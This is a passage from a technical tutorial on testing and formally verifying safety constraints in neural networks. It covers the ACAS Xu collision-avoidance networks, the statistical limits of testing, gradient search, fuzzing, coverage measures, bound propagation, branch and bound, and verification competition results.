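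Finding and fixing failures one at a time doesn't solve the problem either. Common faults appear first, and the rest get harder and harder to find. Littlewood and Strigini cite data from large software systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once every 5,000 years of execution. Butler and Finelli fitted a trend to one program's failure probability per input, which fell from 0.98 to 0.0008 as programmers removed six bugs. If the trend continued, the program would reach the required reliability once they had removed 23 bugs, but finding the last one alone would take 340,000 years.

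Engineers might instead run three versions of a program and use the majority output. If each version fails on one input in a million, and the failures are independent, two or more will fail together on only about 3 inputs in a trillion. But an experiment that Butler and Finelli describe ran 27 versions of one program on a million inputs and found far more shared failures than independence would predict. Showing that shared failures are rare enough would take about as much testing as showing that a single program's failures are.

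These results apply less directly to a constraint on a small neural network, because a computer can test the network much faster than an aircraft would use it. At a million inputs per second, three billion tests would take 50 minutes. Butler and Finelli warn that checking a program's answer often takes longer than producing it, but checking property 8 only requires comparing five scores.

However, the failure rate per flight differs from the failure rate per input, because a controller that receives ten inputs per second processes 360,000 of them in ten hours. Butler and Finelli calculate that it must fail on fewer than about 3 inputs in a quadrillion ($10^{15}$) to meet their requirement. At a million tests per second, establishing that rate with 95% confidence would take about 34 years. The model of how aircraft meet would also have to be extremely accurate. If it omitted an encounter that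 happens once in a million flights, the tests would not cover that encounter.

### Why no finite test set can establish a constraint

More computing power lowers the bound on the violation probability, but it cannot turn a list of passed tests into a proof. The argument for a constraint that forbids a class from ranking first runs as follows:

1. A tester tries finitely many inputs on a network that obeys the constraint.
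2. The precondition region contains infinitely many inputs, so it contains some input $z$ that the tester has not tried.
3. Let $r$ be the distance from $z$ to the nearest tested input, adding up the differences across all the inputs. The function
$$b(x) = \text{ReLU}\Big(1 - \frac{1}{r}\sum_i |x_i - z_i|\Big)$$
equals 1 at $z$ and 0 at every tested input. A ReLU network can compute it, because $|t| = \text{ReLU}(t) + \text{ReLU}(-t)$. With five inputs, this takes ten neurons in one layer and one in the next.
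4. Add a large multiple of $b$ to the score of the forbidden class. The new network breaks the constraint at $z$ and gives exactly the same outputs as the old one at every tested input.
5. A tester who accepts the old network on the strength of its outputs must therefore accept the new one too, and will be wrong.

The argument also holds if the tester chooses each test based on earlier results, because the two networks give the same answers and the tester would therefore choose the same next test for both. Random tests might hit the bump, but narrowing the bump can make that chance arbitrarily small.

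In *Safety Is Π1, Provability Is Σ1*, Kang and Kim (2026) describe the same asymmetry for computer programs, where one forbidden result proves a program unsafe but no finite list of passed tests proves it safe. They also use Turing's halting theorem to show that no method can certify every safe program. This second limit does not apply to ReLU networks with constraints like property 8, because Katz and colleagues proved that their verification procedure eventually reaches an answer for any such network.

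### Smooth networks and the cost of covering the domain

Passed tests should be taken seriously as evidence about trained networks, because these networks are not arbitrary, and one that behaves well at thousands of points may well behave similarly in between. But the ACAS Xu networks came from ordinary training, with no narrow bump added, and still had violations that a 5,000-point test missed. Some faults may also be deliberate. Goldwasser and colleagues proved in 2022, under standard cryptographic assumptions, that someone who trains a model can plant faults that no efficient tester can find by querying it.

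To turn the objection into a proof, we must specify how smooth the network is. Let $g(x)$ be the highest score among the allowed classes minus the highest score among the forbidden ones, so the constraint holds wherever $g$ is positive. Suppose $g$ changes by at most $L$ per unit of distance between inputs, where $L$ is called a *Lipschitz constant*. If a test gives $g(x) = m > 0$, then $g$ is positive at every input closer than $m/L$ to $x$. Each passed test therefore shows that the constraint holds throughout a ball around the test point, and finitely many such balls may cover the whole region.

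Littlewood and Strigini point out that ordinary software does not allow this kind of reasoning, because a tiny change in input can completely change a program's output. A ReLU network has an advantage here because its scores change continuously with its input.

In the spike network, $g$ equals 1 at every test point and can change by up to 10,000 per unit. Each test therefore covers only 0.0001 on either side, and the 1,000 tests together cover about a fifth of the domain. With 5,000 evenly spaced tests, no gap would have been large enough to hide the violation.

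The number of tests grows exponentially with the number of inputs. Scale every input to run from 0 to 1, and suppose each test covers all points that differ from it by at most $r$ in any input. Covering the domain then takes $1/(2r)$ tests per input, so $(1/(2r))^d$ tests for $d$ inputs. The table compares five inputs, as in ACAS Xu, with 784, the number of pixels in a small 28-by-28 image:

| Distance $r$ | Tests for 5 inputs | Tests for 784 inputs |
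|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 32 | about $10^{236}$ |
| 0.05 | 100,000 | $10^{784}$ |
| 0.01 | 312.5 million | about $10^{1332}$ |

The domain for even a small image is therefore too large to cover unless the network is so smooth that each test covers nearly the whole range of every pixel. Coverage could be practical for ACAS Xu, especially because a constraint applies to only part of the domain. Property 8's region would need 600 tests at a distance of 0.05, or 490,000 at 0.01.

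But the distance depends on the network, and it shrinks toward zero as an allowed class and a forbidden class approach a tie. Even a network that obeys the constraint everywhere may come so close to breaking it that covering the region takes an impractical number of tests.

A reliable limit $L$ also has to come from analyzing the network's weights rather than from the tests. The spike network's scores are the same at all 1,000 evenly spaced points, so an engineer who estimated the slope from them would get zero instead of 10,000. One simple method of analyzing the weights bounds how much each layer can magnify a change and multiplies the bounds, but this multiplies their errors too. If the bound were three times too high for each of the seven layers of weights in an ACAS Xu network, $L$ would be 2,187 times too high. With five inputs, the number of tests would then grow by a factor of about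 $5 \times 10^{16}$.

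## Searching for inputs that break a constraint

Most evenly spaced tests fall on inputs where the network is far from violating the constraint. A search instead uses the results of earlier tests to choose the next one. Pass/fail results aren't enough for this, because they don't distinguish a narrow pass from an easy one.

### Turning a constraint into a number

A search therefore replaces the constraint with a *margin*, a number that is negative exactly where the network breaks the constraint. For property 8, the margin can be $g$ from the discussion of smooth networks, the highest allowed score minus the highest forbidden one. Property 2, under which clear of conflict must not rank last, needs a different margin:

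$$g(x) = \text{score for clear of conflict} - \text{lowest score among the four turns}.$$

The scores [100, 900, 300, 140, 500] give a margin of 100 − 140 = −40, so the constraint is violated. If clear of conflict had scored 150 instead of 100, the margin would have been 10 and the constraint would have narrowly held. When a constraint has several parts, its margin is the smallest of their margins if all the parts must hold, and the largest if any one is enough.

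The search then tries to make $g(x)$ as small as possible within the precondition region, and stops as soon as the value is negative.

### Gradient search

Someone who has the network's weights can compute the *gradient* of the margin, which gives the rate at which the margin changes as each input increases. A common method, projected gradient descent, uses it as follows:

1. Pick a random starting point in the precondition region. If the margin there is negative, stop.
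2. Compute the gradient. Decrease every input whose increase would raise the margin, and increase every input whose increase would lower it.
3. If an input has left its permitted range, move it back to the nearest permitted value. This is the projection, and without it the search could report "violations" at inputs the constraint does not cover.
4. Compute the new margin. Stop if it is negative, and otherwise go back to step 2.
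5. After a fixed number of steps without success, restart from a new random point.

The size of the steps matters because inputs can have very different ranges. In property 8's region, the distance to the intruder varies by 60,760 feet and its relative heading by 0.2 radians, so a step of 0.1 would be negligible for the distance but half the range for the heading. Zhang and Sui (2026), in *Tensor-Based Batch Fuzzing with Adaptive Perturbation Scaling for Deep Neural Networks*, make each step a fixed share of the input's range. At 10%, crossing the range takes about ten steps. Their program also works on many constraints at once. On three sets of image-recognition tasks, it found up to four times as many violations as a program that handled one input at a time and ran for the same time.

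Here is a case that suits gradient search. A network has five inputs between 0 and 1. Its "safe" score is the sum of the inputs, its "unsafe" score is always 0.25, and "safe" must always have the higher score. The margin is

$$g(x) = x_1 + x_2 + x_3 + x_4 + x_5 - 0.25.$$

The violations lie in one corner, where all five inputs are close to zero. They fill $0.25^5/120$ of the domain, or about 0.0008%, so 1,000 random points would all miss them 99.2% of the time. A gradient search with steps of 0.1 gets there in seven steps:

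| Step | Inputs | Margin |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.9, 0.3, 0.6, 0.2, 0.7 | 2.45 |
| 2 | 0.7, 0.1, 0.4, 0, 0.5 | 1.45 |
| 4 | 0.5, 0, 0.2, 0, 0.3 | 0.75 |
| 6 | 0.3, 0, 0, 0, 0.1 | 0.15 |
| 7 | 0.2, 0, 0, 0, 0 | −0.05 |

The search would succeed from any other starting point too, because the margin slopes toward the same corner everywhere.

The spike network's margin equals 1 everywhere except between 0.5002 and 0.5008, so a search that starts at 0.3 finds a gradient of zero and never moves. Restarts help only if one of them lands on the spike. There is a 55% chance that 1,000 random restarts all miss it, which is only slightly better than the 67% chance that 1,000 random tests miss the violation. A search that lands on the edge of the spike also needs steps shorter than 0.0005, or it will jump over the violation.

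Small changes to a ReLU neuron's inputs have no effect while its total is negative, so ReLU networks can have flat regions. Few trained networks are as flat as this one, but a search can also get stuck at a low point where the margin is still positive. The search's success depends on the share $q$ of starting points from which it reaches a violation, since $R$ random restarts all fail with probability $(1-q)^R$. This share is 100% in the five-input example and at most 0.06% in the spike network.

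### Mutation-based fuzzing

*Fuzzing* needs neither gradients nor access to the weights. Software testers developed it to make programs crash by feeding them random variations of ordinary inputs. For neural networks, Zhang and Sui describe the usual loop:

1. Start with a pool of inputs, called seeds.
2. Choose a seed, favouring those that earlier led to something new.
3. Change it at random and move the result back into the permitted region if necessary.
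4. Run the network and record any violation.
5. Add the new input to the pool if it broke the constraint or increased *coverage*, a measure of how much of the network's behaviour the tests have exercised.

The loop repeats until time runs out. Because step 5 decides which inputs the search builds on, small changes can add up to a large one in a useful direction. *One Fuzzer, Many Reasoners* (2026) tested how much this selection contributes, using systems that combine neural networks with symbolic reasoning. It compared two versions of a fuzzer with the same seeds, mutations and number of tries. One chose at random which inputs to develop further, and the other used five signals, including constraint violations and novelty. The guided version did better in all nine combinations of dataset and model, with 12.68% against 1.13% in one of them.

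### Searching over simulated encounters

For a controller, the search can vary a whole simulated encounter instead of one input. It can change the starting positions and speeds, the intruder's manoeuvres, and the sensor errors at each moment. With five starting values and an intruder turn rate for each of 50 time steps, the search has 55 numbers to adjust.

The margin then describes the whole encounter. A near mid-air collision means that two aircraft come within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically at the same moment. If $h_t$ and $v_t$ are the horizontal and vertical distances at time $t$, a suitable margin is

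$$\min_t\; \max\!\left(\frac{h_t}{500}, \frac{v_t}{100}\right) - 1.$$

If the aircraft are 800 feet apart horizontally and 50 feet apart vertically at the worst moment of an encounter, the margin is 0.6. The search changes some of the 55 numbers, runs the simulation again and keeps changes that lower the margin.

Gradients are less useful here because the network's scores affect the flight only by determining which of five advisories is chosen. A small change at the start of an encounter usually leaves every advisory the same, but a slightly larger one can change an advisory and send the aircraft on a different course. The gradient does not predict this jump. Searches over encounters therefore often use mutation or tree search, which explores sequences of events and spends more time on promising branches.

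A search with full control of the intruder aircraft may make it chase the other aircraft until they collide, which reveals little about the collision-avoidance system. One remedy is to reward the search for finding encounters that are probable as well as dangerous. Ritchie Lee, Mykel Kochenderfer and colleagues did this in 2015 with a prototype of ACAS X, using a method they called adaptive stress testing. The search still can't find encounters that the simulator can't produce.

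### Fuzzing networks that stimulate the nervous system

Downing, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Fuzzing the brain*, applied fuzzing to networks for visual prostheses, implants that produce sensations of light by stimulating the retina or the visual cortex. The networks turn a camera image into electrical pulses, with 225 electrodes for the retina and 60 for the cortex. The pulses must stay within four limits for every possible image, so the precondition region is the whole input domain:

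| Constraint | Retina | Cortex |
|---|---|---|
| Both halves of a pulse fit into the time before the next pulse | 2 × duration ≤ 1 / frequency | Always satisfied |
| Charge per electrode | 0.628 microcoulombs | 0.0204 microcoulombs |
| Total current at any instant | 6 milliamperes | 3.6 milliamperes |
| Electrodes active at once | 100 | 30 |

At 50 pulses per second, for example, each half of a pulse can last at most 10 milliseconds. The cortical networks cannot break this constraint because their pulse frequency and duration are fixed.

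Each time the fuzzer chose a seed image, it made ten variants by rotating, shifting, blurring, brightening or otherwise altering it. Downing and colleagues ran 15 strategies for the same length of time. Four used no coverage measure, five measured coverage by the activity of the network's neurons, and six used new measures based on inputs, outputs or violations.

The two best strategies sorted outputs into bins. One divided each safety-relevant quantity by its limit, so 0.8 meant 80% of the permitted charge and anything above 1 was a violation. An image whose output landed in an empty bin joined the pool, which steered the search toward outputs near and beyond the limits. The other strategy binned the amplitude, frequency and duration at each electrode without regard to the limits. Both found more violations, and more varied ones, than fully random images or any of the neuron-based measures.

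A simpler strategy found even more violations. It made many slightly different copies of the seed with the most violations, so most of what it found was the same failure repeated, and it scored far below average on diversity. A raw count of violations is therefore a poor measure of how well a search works.

The study quantifies violations for only one network, a retinal one with more than 500,000 violations of the pulse-timing and charge limits combined. Ordinary validation had shown no sign of them. The network's validation loss, which measures its error on held-out images, was 0.0500, lower than the 0.0537 to 0.0703 of five related networks. The comparison is rough because those five came from a later version with more training data.

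However, the loss could not have revealed the violations, because it measures how well the stimulation reproduces the image, not whether it stays within the four limits. Checking the limits on the validation images might have revealed some violations. The count of 500,000 violations also doesn't give a violation rate, because the fuzzer deliberately built on inputs that had produced unusual outputs.

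Training the networks to avoid unsafe pulses reduced violations but sometimes replaced one kind with another. For example, a penalty on long pulses led to fewer charge violations but more current violations. Every cortical variant still had some violations. These results come from simulations, and clinical devices have separate safeguards that clip or drop unsafe pulses before they reach the patient.

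### The dispute over neuron coverage

The neuron-based measures that did worse in that study go back to *DeepXplore* (2017), which introduced *neuron coverage*, the share of neurons whose output exceeds a threshold on at least one test. The idea comes from software testing, where a line of code that no test has run could contain any fault. *DeepXplore* found that 10,000 test images of handwritten digits activated only 57.7% to 83.6% of the neurons in three networks, which suggested that large parts of the networks had not been tested.

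However, unlike a line of code, a neuron can be active in many combinations with others. The single test $x = 1$ activates all three neurons in the spike network, so neuron coverage is 100%, but the violation remains undetected. *Towards Improved Testing For Deep Learning* (2019) reports that, in practice, 25 random inputs can bring neuron coverage close to 100% while faulty behaviour remains to be found.

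High-coverage test sets had seemed good at finding faults. *Structural Coverage Criteria for Neural Networks Could Be Misleading* (2019) argued that this was probably because the test generators also searched for errors directly.

Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?*, tested whether raising neuron coverage exposes more errors. They gave two gradient-based search methods an extra term that rewarded inputs for activating more neurons, and used them to generate 2,095 test sets for eight networks. Only 2 of 64 results showed a strong positive correlation between coverage and errors exposed, and 33 were negative. Higher coverage also tended to make the images less natural. They concluded that neuron coverage is a poor goal for generating tests, but not that it is useless.

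Later measures replaced the on-off threshold with richer descriptions of neuron activity. One of them, NLC, uses the variance of neurons' outputs and how those outputs vary together. In *Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"*, Kim, Humbatova and colleagues (2026) point out that NLC can fall when a tester adds tests. If two tests produce outputs of 10 and −10 at a neuron, the variance is 100. Adding two tests with outputs of 5 and −5 reduces it to 62.5, even though the larger set still includes the first two tests. NLC's inventors had proposed ignoring tests that lower the value, but the result then depends on the order of the tests, and it varied by up to 10.42% in Kim and colleagues' experiments. Kim and colleagues accept that NLC may still help guide a search.

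The choice of coverage measure may affect running time more than results. *FuzzInsight* (Vekariya, Faghih and Pretschner, 2026) compared seven measures in 84 fuzzing set-ups on image classifiers. The measures led to broadly similar coverage and similar benefits when the networks were trained on the errors found, but the fastest took about two hours on average and the slowest more than two days. Comparing coverage measures cannot show whether any of them works better than a search without coverage.

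Testers have less reason to rely on neuron activity when they have a written safety constraint, because the margin measures how close an input is to violating it. Neuron coverage only describes which parts of the network the tests have used. Output coverage has a clearer purpose, since it can stop a search from finding the same violation thousands of times.

### What a failed search shows

When a search succeeds, anyone can check the result by running the network on the input it found. The check is unreliable only when the output is very close to the constraint's limit, because two programs may round the same calculation differently. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes how the annual contest for verification tools now handles such cases. The input must lie exactly within the precondition region.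 If the output misses a violation by no more than 0.0001, the tool still earns its points, but the result does not invalidate another tool's proof that the constraint holds.

A search that finds no violation is harder to interpret. Zhou, Shen and colleagues (2024), in *SoundnessBench*, built networks with known violations, mainly to catch verifiers that wrongly declare a constraint proved. They trained 26 small networks to sort inputs of 10 to 75 numbers into two classes. Each constraint required the network to keep an input in the same class when each of its numbers changed by up to a fixed limit of 0.2 or 0.5.

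For each of ten constraints per network, they picked a random point near the edge of the permitted region and trained the network to misclassify it. At the same time, they repeatedly ran a gradient search for violations and trained the network to correctly classify the inputs the search found. This removed the violations that were easy to find and, ideally, left the planted one.

The two aims conflict, so Zhou and colleagues used two techniques to reconcile them. They stopped training the network toward the wrong class at the planted point once that class led by 0.01, because a larger lead made the violation easier to find. They also kept training on points that the search had found in up to 300 earlier rounds. When they used only the points from the latest round, no planted violation stayed hidden in any of the four settings they tried.

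They then attacked the finished networks with a much stronger search that used 1,000 random restarts of 5,000 steps each, plus AutoAttack, a standard combination of several search methods. The search found no violation in 206 of the 260 regions, or 79%. In ten networks it missed all ten planted violations, and in one it found all ten.

Zhou and colleagues trained these networks to defeat this kind of search, so the 79% is not an estimate for ordinary networks. It does show that a search of five million steps can miss a violation in a region that contains one. The competition still uses a version of the benchmark. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (2025) reports that all of the benchmark's constraints were false in that year's edition.

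Random tests might have done no better. In one network with 25 inputs, the planted violations were on average about 0.00026 away from a correctly classified input, in a region that extends 0.5 in each direction. If the violations filled a cube extending 0.00026 in each direction, they would make up about $10^{-82}$ of the region's volume.

A random sample with no violations limits how common violations can be, because its tests are independent. A search that finds no violations gives no such limit, because each input depends on the previous one and the chance of finding a violation depends on the shape of the margin. On the flat part of the spike network, a 5,000-step search tests the same input 5,000 times.

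The starting points are an exception if the search draws them independently and uniformly, because they are then a random sample. If none of 1,000 starting points violates the constraint, the 95% upper bound on the share of the region that violates it is 0.3%. Treating all five million steps as random tests would give an unjustified bound of 0.00006%, which is 5,000 times lower.

A thousand failed restarts also show, at the same confidence, that the search reaches a violation from less than 0.3% of starting points. To get a tighter bound on the violation probability $p$ from this, the tester would need to know how much larger $q$ is than $p$. If $q$ were at least 100 times $p$, the bound on $p$ would drop to 0.003%. But $q/p$ is about 123,000 in the five-input example and at most 1.5 in the spike network, and the tester can't tell from a failed search which kind of network they have.

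A tester could instead measure how often the search succeeds on similar networks with known violations. Suppose it succeeds on 90% of them, and the tester initially puts the chance that the new network has a violation at 50%. After a failed search, that chance falls to 9%. With the 21% success rate on the networks of Zhou and colleagues, it falls only to 44%. The result depends on which networks the tester judges to be similar.

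Some programs make a failed search conclusive by keeping track of what they have ruled out. *Adaptive Branch-and-Bound Tree Exploration for Neural Network Verification* (Fukuda, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes one that splits the problem into cases according to whether particular neurons are active. For each case, the program calculates a lower bound on the margin. It rules out cases with a positive bound and prioritizes those with a very negative one, where a violation seems more likely. This ordering made it up to 24.7 times faster than existing verifiers on image classifiers. If the program rules out every case, it has proved that the constraint holds.

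## Proving a constraint for every input

A program can rule out violations for infinitely many inputs at once by calculating with ranges instead of single numbers. If $x$ lies anywhere between −1 and 1, then $x + 0.5$ lies between −0.5 and 1.5. Proving this for every $x$ in the range takes only two additions, one for each end. A verifier calculates such ranges through the network, ending with the range of the margin, the number that is negative exactly where the network breaks the constraint. If the lower end of the margin's range is positive, the constraint holds for every input in the starting range.

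### Interval bounds on two neurons

Take a network with one input $x$ between −1 and 1 and two neurons:

$$h_1 = \text{ReLU}(x), \qquad h_2 = \text{ReLU}(x + 0.5).$$

The "safe" score is $1 + h_1$, the "unsafe" score is $h_2$, and "safe" must always have the higher score. The margin is

$$g(x) = 1 + h_1 - h_2.$$

Over the whole input range, $h_1$ lies between 0 and 1, and $h_2$ lies between 0 and 1.5. Combining the smallest $h_1$ with the largest $h_2$ gives a lower bound on the margin of 1 + 0 − 1.5 = −0.5. Because this bound is negative, the calculation does not prove the constraint.

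The constraint is nevertheless true. The margin equals 1 up to $x = -0.5$, falls to 0.5 at $x = 0$ and stays there. Like the bounds in the retraining method ART, the interval bound combines values that never occur together. Here, $h_1$ is 0 only when $x$ is 0 or less, and $h_2$ reaches 1.5 only when $x$ is 1.

Splitting the input range, as ART does, reduces this error:

| Range of $x$ | $h_1$ | $h_2$ | Lower bound on margin |
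|---|---|---|---|
| −1 to 1 | 0 to 1 | 0 to 1.5 | −0.5 |
| −1 to 0 | 0 | 0 to 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 0 to 1 | 0 to 1 | 0.5 to 1.5 | −0.5 |
| 0 to 0.5 | 0 to 0.5 | 0.5 to 1 | 0 |
| 0.5 to 1 | 0.5 to 1 | 1 to 1.5 | 0 |
| 0 to 0.25 | 0 to 0.25 | 0.5 to 0.75 | 0.25 |

The left half already has a positive bound, so it needs no further work. On the right half, the bound is 0.5 minus the width of the piece, so each of the four quarters gets a bound of 0.25. The left half and these quarters cover the whole input range, so their positive bounds prove the constraint for every input, including those between the points a finite test set would check. The proof needs no separate limit on how steeply the scores can change, because the ranges come directly from the weights.

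Splitting works best with few inputs, because the number of pieces can grow exponentially with the number of inputs, like the number of tests needed to cover a domain. A verifier can save work by splitting only the pieces on which it has not yet proved the constraint, but this rarely makes input splitting practical for images.

### Why a failed bound means "unknown"

A lower bound of −0.5 means only that the calculation cannot rule out a margin that low. If we remove $h_1$ from the "safe" score, the margin becomes $1 - h_2$. The interval bound is still −0.5, but the network now violates the constraint, since the margin at $x = 1$ is −0.5. The same bound therefore comes from one network that obeys the constraint and one that violates it.

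For this reason, a verifier should report "unknown" when its bound is negative, and "violated" only when it has found an input that breaks the constraint. Many verifiers search for such an input first, using random samples or the gradient search described earlier, and compute bounds only if the search fails.

### Linear bounds

Intervals lose the information that both neurons depend on the same $x$. Linear bounds keep some of it. CROWN, a method that Huan Zhang and colleagues introduced in 2018, encloses each neuron between two straight lines. If a neuron's total $z$ can be anywhere from a negative number $l$ to a positive number $u$, then

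$$\alpha z \;\le\; \text{ReLU}(z) \;\le\; \frac{u}{u-l}\,(z - l).$$

The upper line joins the two ends of the ReLU graph. The lower line passes through zero and can have any slope $\alpha$ from 0 to 1. If the range of $z$ does not cross zero, the graph is already a straight line and needs no approximation.

In the example, the total of the second neuron ranges from −0.5 to 1.5, so $h_2 \le 0.75(x + 1)$. For the first neuron, $h_1 \ge \alpha x$. Substituting both into the margin gives

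$$g(x) \;\ge\; 1 + \alpha x - 0.75(x+1) \;=\; 0.25 + (\alpha - 0.75)\,x.$$

A straight line takes its lowest value at one end of the range, so the bound is $0.25 - |\alpha - 0.75|$. The result depends on the slope:

| Slope $\alpha$ | Lower bound on margin |
|---|---|
| 0 | −0.5 |
| 1 | 0 |
| 0.75 | 0.25 |

CROWN sets the slope by a fixed rule, typically to 0 or 1, and neither value proves the constraint here. A later version, α-CROWN, adjusts the slopes step by step to raise the bound. In this example, it would move the slope toward 0.75 and prove the constraint without splitting anything, though the bound of 0.25 is still only half the true minimum.

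In a deeper network, the program works backwards from the margin. It replaces the last layer of neurons with lines that depend on the layer before, then does the same to that layer, and so on until only the inputs remain. Each replacement can add error, so the bounds tend to get looser as the network gets deeper. The calculation is mostly multiplying large tables of numbers, which graphics processors do very quickly.

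### Exact encoding

Another approach avoids approximation by giving each neuron a variable $b$ that can only be 1 (active) or 0 (inactive). For the second neuron, with total $z = x + 0.5$, the conditions are

$$h \ge 0, \qquad h \ge z, \qquad h \le 1.5\,b, \qquad h \le z + 0.5\,(1-b).$$

If $b = 1$, the second and fourth conditions force $h = z$. If $b = 0$, the first and third force $h = 0$. These are the two cases of the ReLU function. The numbers 1.5 and 0.5 come from the range of $z$, so tighter bounds on the neurons also make the encoding more efficient.

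The result is a *mixed-integer linear program*, a standard type of optimisation problem. Existing software can find the smallest margin, along with an input that produces it. The example has two neurons and therefore four combinations:

| First neuron | Second neuron | Inputs | Smallest margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inactive | Inactive | −1 to −0.5 | 1 |
| Inactive | Active | −0.5 to 0 | 0.5 |
| Active | Active | 0 to 1 | 0.5 |
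| Active | Inactive | None | – |

The smallest margin is exactly 0.5. An ACAS Xu network has 300 neurons, each of which can be active or inactive. That allows up to $2^{300}$ combinations, or about $2 \times 10^{90}$, so no program could check them one at a time.

### Branch and bound

Most current verifiers combine quick bounds with exact case-splitting. Elsaleh, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts*, describe the usual procedure for ReLU networks:

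1. Compute bounds for the whole region. If they prove the constraint, stop.
2. Otherwise, pick a neuron that could be either active or inactive, and create one case for each.
3. Compute new bounds for both cases. Drop a case if the bounds prove the constraint there or show that no input can produce it.
4. If a violating input turns up in any case, report it and stop.
5. Keep splitting the remaining cases until none are left.

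In the example, a single split on the first neuron is enough. When that neuron is active, $x$ is at least 0, so the second neuron is active too and the margin is exactly $1 + x - (x + 0.5) = 0.5$. When it is inactive, $h_1$ is 0 and $h_2$ is at most 0.5, so the margin is at least 0.5. Interval bounds needed five pieces to reach a weaker result.

Here, making the first neuron inactive simply halves the input range. In a deeper layer, a neuron's total depends on many inputs at once, so fixing its state does not give a simple range for each input. β-CROWN instead accounts for the neuron's state by adding a term to the bound. Suppose the program kept the full input range for the inactive case, along with the old line for $h_2$. Its bound would be $0.25 - 0.75x$, which falls to −0.5 at $x = 1$, although that input does not belong to the case. The first neuron's total, $x$, is never positive in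 this case, so adding $\beta x$ with $\beta \ge 0$ cannot raise the expression for inputs that do belong, and the result is still a valid lower bound. With $\beta = 0.75$, the $x$ terms cancel and the bound becomes 0.25 everywhere.

Branch and bound can be complete because there are finitely many combinations of active and inactive neurons. Once a case fixes the state of every neuron, the network is linear within that case, and a program can compute the smallest margin exactly. In practice, the aim is to drop most cases long before every neuron is fixed.

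A verifier can also reuse the cases it has ruled out. In the example, no input makes the first neuron active and the second inactive. Once the verifier has recorded this, it can skip that combination whenever it checks a smaller region of the same network. Elsaleh and colleagues added this kind of memory to Marabou, a successor to Reluplex, and made it up to 1.9 times faster on tasks that involve many related questions.

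### Why the worst case takes exponential time

If the bounds never rule out a case, each new split doubles the number of cases. Katz and colleagues proved that verifying ReLU networks is *NP-complete*. Nobody knows a method that solves any NP-complete problem quickly in every case, and a fast method for one would give a fast method for all of them.

One of the competition's benchmarks, SAT ReLU, shows the connection by turning logic puzzles into networks. Each puzzle asks whether some choice of true and false values satisfies a list of clauses, such as "$p$ or $q$ or not $r$". With 1 for true and 0 for false, a single neuron can check that clause:

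$$\text{ReLU}(r - p - q).$$

A neuron outputs 1 if its clause is false and 0 if it is true. Other neurons detect inputs that are neither 0 nor 1. The network then violates its constraint at some input exactly when the puzzle has a solution, so a verifier that was fast on every network could also solve every puzzle of this type quickly.

A puzzle with 100 variables has about $10^{30}$ possible assignments, but in 2025 three verifiers solved all 100 of the benchmark's networks, which had up to 100 variables. The exponential limit applies to the hardest networks, and many others are much easier.

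How hard a network is to verify depends on how its neurons are arranged as well as on the function it computes. Ladner and colleagues describe a program, Relusplitter, that rewrites a network so that more of its neurons can be either active or inactive, without changing the network's outputs. This gives the verifier more cases to consider. An engineer could instead train a network to have fewer such neurons, making it easier to verify.

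### Reluplex on ACAS Xu

Reluplex, which Katz and colleagues published in 2017, could handle networks about ten times as large as any that earlier methods had verified. It extends the simplex method, a classic algorithm for linear optimisation. Reluplex starts with values that may break the ReLU rule at some neurons, repairs them one at a time, and splits a neuron into two cases only if it needs repeated repairs.

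Katz and colleagues checked the ten ACAS Xu constraints on 171 combinations of constraint and network. They proved 130, found violations in 36 and ran out of time on five:

| Property | Networks | Result | Total time (hours) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45 | 41 proved, 4 timed out | 109.6 for the proofs |
| 2 | 36 | 1 proved, 35 violated | 23.0 |
| 3 | 42 | All proved | 7.8 |
| 4 | 42 | All proved | 3.5 |
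| 5 | 1 | Proved | 5.4 |
| 6 | 1 | Proved | 50.1 |
| 7 | 1 | Timed out | – |
| 8 | 1 | Violated | 11.1 |
| 9 | 1 | Proved | 27.7 |
| 10 | 1 | Proved | 5.5 |

The count of 35 violations for property 2 was probably one too high, since later work lists 34.

For property 8, Reluplex needed 11 hours and about 117,000 case splits to find a violation. That is a lot of computing for a small network, but the number of splits is negligible compared with the $2^{300}$ possible combinations. The violation proved that the property does not always hold, which 5,000 random tests had not settled.

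A timeout leaves open whether a network satisfies its constraint, as the five Reluplex timeouts illustrate. Later verifiers proved property 1 for the four networks on which Reluplex had timed out, but found that the network tested for property 7 violates it.

### What verifiers can prove now

The annual verification competition measures progress by giving every tool the same questions on machines of equal cost. Each question consists of a network, a constraint and a time limit. A tool earns 10 points for a correct answer and loses 150 for a wrong one, so guessing raises a tool's expected score only if more than 15 in 16 guesses are right. The organisers usually don't know the true answer in advance. If two tools disagree, the one that reports a violation must produce an input that violates the constraint.

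The ACAS Xu networks are no longer a serious challenge for verification tools. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* gives results for 186 ACAS Xu questions with a limit of 116 seconds each. Three tools answered all of them, proving the constraint in 139 cases and finding a violation in 47. The property 6 proof that took Reluplex 50 hours now takes less than two minutes, and nnenum proved some of the constraints in under two seconds. Some of this improvement comes from better hardware, since nnenum ran on a machine with 64 virtual processors.

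The 47 violations are not directly comparable to the 36 that Reluplex found, because the competition checks properties 1 to 4 on all 45 networks. Katz and colleagues left out 15 of these property-network combinations because the property was not meant for that network, so a violation in one of them is not evidence of a fault.

The best tools also answer most of the questions in the competition as a whole:

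| | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Tools | 7 | 13 |
| Questions in the main track | 2,699 | 3,373 |
| Answered by the best tool | 2,575 (95%) | 3,164 (94%) |
| Answered by the second-best tool | 2,437 (90%) | 3,108 (92%) |

α,β-CROWN won in both years. It combines the methods described above and uses the exact encoding for some smaller networks. Vibecheck, which its developers created in two months with the AI coding tool Claude Code, came second in 2026. The questions changed between the two years, so the small drop in the winner's percentage does not mean verifiers got worse.

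SuperSimple, a deliberately simple 2026 entry, gives an idea of how much branch and bound contributes. It runs a gradient search and then computes linear bounds without splitting. It found 1,007 violations, 85% as many as the winner, but only 544 proofs, 27% as many. Running without a graphics processor may account for part of the gap, but the comparison suggests that a simple search can find most of the violations in these benchmarks and that most of the proofs require more work.

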